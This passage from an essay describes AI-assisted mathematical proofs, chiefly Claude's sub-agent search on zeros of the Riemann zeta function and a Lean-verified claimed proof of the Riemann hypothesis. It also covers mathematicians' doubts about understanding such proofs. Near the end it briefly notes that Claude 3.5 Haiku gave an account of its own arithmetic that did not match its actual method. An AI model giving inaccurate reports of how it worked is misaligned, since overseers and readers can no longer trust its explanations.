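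The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad told Nautilus that Hales's proof, unlike many other brute-force proofs, led to new conceptual insights. His examples include Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight and 24 dimensions. The connection can't be very direct, because Viazovska's proof in eight dimensions relies on one specially constructed function, not on Hales's list of cases. Mathematicians may have become interested in the subject because of Hales's proof without getting the idea they needed from it.

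### Sixty agents and a short argument

AI models have since found proofs whose history is partly on record. The best-documented one concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, which can be drawn as points on a plane. The points where the function is zero govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved this for at least five twelfths of them, about 42%. In *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude raised the share to two thirds.

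Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes the search. Jarred Sumner, who posed the problem, asked Claude to resume earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. One instance of Claude, the coordinator, wrote tasks for other instances, which worked separately and reported back. It launched sixty of these sub-agents in a little over two days:

| What the sub-agent turned out to be for | Number |
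|---|---|
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts at the Riemann hypothesis, refuted, closed or unused | 30 |
| Useful to the paper but not to the proof | 6 |
| Other results | 7 |
| Checking claims | 13 |
| Writing and searching the literature | 2 |

Two of the thirty attempts never ran, because Sumner interrupted them. The coordinator had 106 ideas from an earlier session, none of which was even a partial proof, and used them as a list of things not to repeat. It asked the sub-agents to test their arguments on functions that resemble the zeta function but are known to have zeros off the line, because an argument that works equally well for those functions can't prove the hypothesis.

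The decisive step grew out of a failed attempt by a sub-agent, R4, to construct an object that would make the hypothesis follow automatically. R4 found that a quantity that had to be positive was often negative. Twelve hours later, when Sumner asked for new directions, the coordinator considered whether counting the negative values could limit the number of zeros off the line. The next sub-agent, E2, found that the relevant count was always zero, so this plan failed too. E2 then counted positive values instead and concluded that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. The coordinator first responded, "my prior is that it's wrong", and sent the proof to three other instances of Claude acting as hostile referees. After Sumner wrote "Push it to 2/3", another sub-agent found the inequality that raised the bound to 2/3.

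The resulting argument is short. It uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, which has certain characteristic values called eigenvalues. Claude computes the same matrix from the zeros and from the primes. For a stretch with N zeros, the primes show that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. The zeros show where these totals come from. In the simplest case, where the zeros are far enough apart not to interfere, it works like this:

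1. A zero on the line contributes an eigenvalue of 1. Two such zeros add 2 to the sum of the squares.
2. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Each pair contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue, which together add up to 2. The positive one must then be larger than 2, so the pair adds more than 4 to the sum of the squares.
3. If a share q of the zeros lies off the line, the squares add up to at least (1 − q)N + 2qN, which is (1 + q)N.
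4. The total is only 4N/3, so q is at most one third, and at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the line.

The last sub-agent's inequality shows that the bound still holds when the zeros interfere. Hugh Montgomery worked out the two totals in 1973, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis to interpret them. Other mathematicians had identified the need for this assumption as the remaining obstacle, and Claude's linear algebra removed it.

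The search was among approaches, and like Oltean's search for Nim formulas, it found something that uses structure. It wasn't exhaustive, because nobody has a list of all possible approaches. The coordinator also learned from R4's failure where to look next, as the burglar does from the click of the lock.

The record has limits as evidence. Claude wrote all of it from the logs, no person edited it, and Anthropic says that nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it. Claude also grouped the sub-agents after it knew which had succeeded. The paper is better supported, since it comes with a computer-checked version of its main theorems and two human mathematicians at Anthropic studied it. It also states that the result has no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis. The facts it uses also hold for some functions with zeros off the critical line, so this method couldn't have led to a full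 proof. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the original request.

A short argument can also be hard to find in the text that contains it. Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist, spent two hours that August on a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, apparently this one, and gave up. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, he thought the paper had some merit but found it too complicated and not human.

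### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who had studied Claude's paper, was also working with Claude on other problems. In July 2026 they had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim that certain systems of polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified their counterexample. The counterexample is little evidence of how Claude solves problems, because people can check it without knowing how it was found. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, Timothy Gowers said that a computer could find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Buzzard told Fortune in July that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible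 text.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Testing zeros could never have produced a proof, because there are infinitely many of them. Computers had already checked trillions and found them all on the critical line. Luck may have helped someone find the right argument, but the argument has to cover all the zeros by using some regularity they share.

In a statement that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. To limit how many points a curve can have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at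 most ten points.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then found a series of surprising steps. In his main example, which involves a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, constructions that turn one kind of mathematical object into another. Each lift corresponds to one repetition. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he is not neutral, but he describes a specific mathematical choice that other experts can examine.

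Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, and that the code compiles and gives a valid proof of exactly that statement. Several independent checkers in different programming languages accepted it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems also cover the Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function.

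These checks leave little reason for Tymoczko's worry about correctness, and the proof relies much less on trusting one program than in 1976. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Alpöge had also said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) repeated this as fact. Techno-Science (2026) reports that on 23 November Alpöge said the page count had been a joke and apologised.

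### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published two shorter versions that prove the same results. Comparing them with other formal proofs helps to interpret their length, although the proofs use different languages and libraries:

| Formal proof | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, Hales and colleagues | about 500,000 |
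| Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude, September 2026 | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17.4 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable version | about 300,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | about 76,000 |

The figures for Kepler and Fermat come from The Indian Express. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude translated a simplified form of Andrew Wiles's proof, which mathematicians have understood for decades, and still needed 13 million lines. The length of the Riemann code is therefore poor evidence that its argument lacks structure. Much of that length may reflect how Claude writes Lean.

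One way to shorten such a proof is to have a program remove steps that nothing else depends on. This leaves the argument unchanged, and Alpöge acknowledges that the original contains many unnecessary developments. The other way is to rewrite the proof with shorter derivations, which can introduce ideas that the original lacked. The line counts don't show how much each method contributed to the reduction. Lean can check every new version, so whoever shortens the proof can try bold changes without risking an unnoticed mistake.

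The compact version doesn't by itself show that the first solver had understood the problem, because someone else may have found the shorter way later. Similarly, the short rule for Wythoff's game doesn't show whether a player who uses a table understands the game. It matters whether the main ideas were already in the original, and some evidence suggests they were. Alpöge mentioned Stepanov's method and the chain of theta lifts on the first day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 265-page guide to the proof by 22 November, three days before the shorter versions appeared. He wrote it with help from Claude and two other AI systems, so it isn't an entirely independent reading.

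Rubinstein has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz. It connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and this conflict leads to the exponent ½ in the hypothesis. A reader can follow this idea without reading the code, but it is still far from a full proof. In the November version of Rubinstein's guide, a central step depended on 13 assumptions that the guide didn't prove.

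An earlier AI proof became much shorter still. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", the claim that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* explains that one manuscript confines their real parts to between 1/8 and 7/8, while the full hypothesis requires exactly ½. Superinteressante reports that the paper had 49 pages, and that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. He had also called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written.

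Half a page is enough only for readers who already know the field. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed some of the techniques used in the proof, which Dunn describes in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a description depends on the language, which here includes years of Radziwiłł's own work. His summary shows that the long paper contained a compact idea, but not whether OpenAI's model could have picked it out.

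### Whose understanding?

Most complaints about these proofs concern how well readers can understand them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Superinteressante reports that Filippo Nuccio finds practically all the number theory of the last fifty years in it. Terence Tao argues that a machine's proof can pass every check and still lack what he calls the penumbra, the additional insight that comes with a proof when people work it out themselves. Someone who has spent months on failed attempts knows which steps matter and which are technical details, and writes accordingly.

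Tao divides mathematical work into finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, helping the community to digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He says AI and Lean have sped up the first two but can't do the others alone. The process ends with what he calls a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Gowers's fear that within a decade or two there could be an enormous mathematical literature that no human community really understands.

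The record of Claude's August search contains some of what Tao misses, because it describes the failed attempts and what came of them. But if readers can't rely on its mathematics, they have to work through the failures again to learn from them. Even a verified proof may come with an unreliable explanation. According to a preprint mentioned in The Indian Express, the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. The checker would accept the Lean proof whether or not it matched the paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 also didn't match the method it used.

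None of this settles whether Claude understands the Riemann proof. A proof can be clear to its author even when readers can't follow it, as Hales's was while his referees were giving up. With the Riemann proof, even the human author claims only partial understanding. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he said his knowledge of higher-rank automorphic forms was limited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. By contrast, Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had worked on his own proof for almost twelve years without AI, but his 940-page draft was still incomplete.

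The evidence about Claude is mixed. Its choice of √X as the length of the chain suggests that it grasped how the parts of the argument depend on one another, and it also helped to shorten and explain the proof. But Alpöge had guided Claude for months and chosen the setting in which the idea worked, so some of the credit belongs to them jointly. A good test would be to ask Claude, without access to the existing explanations, which step of the proof fails for a function that has zeros off the line. This test is a much more advanced version of the question about Wythoff's game, and the coordinator's controls in August were an earlier version of it.

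Another test, for people as well as models, is whether a method transfers to other problems. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof's method to further relatives of the zeta function. An independent check found that the new code compiles. However, the code assumes three results from the literature as axioms, and at the beginning of December nobody had confirmed that its versions match the published theorems. If the extension holds, mathematicians will have applied the method to new problems before any of them could fully explain the original proof.
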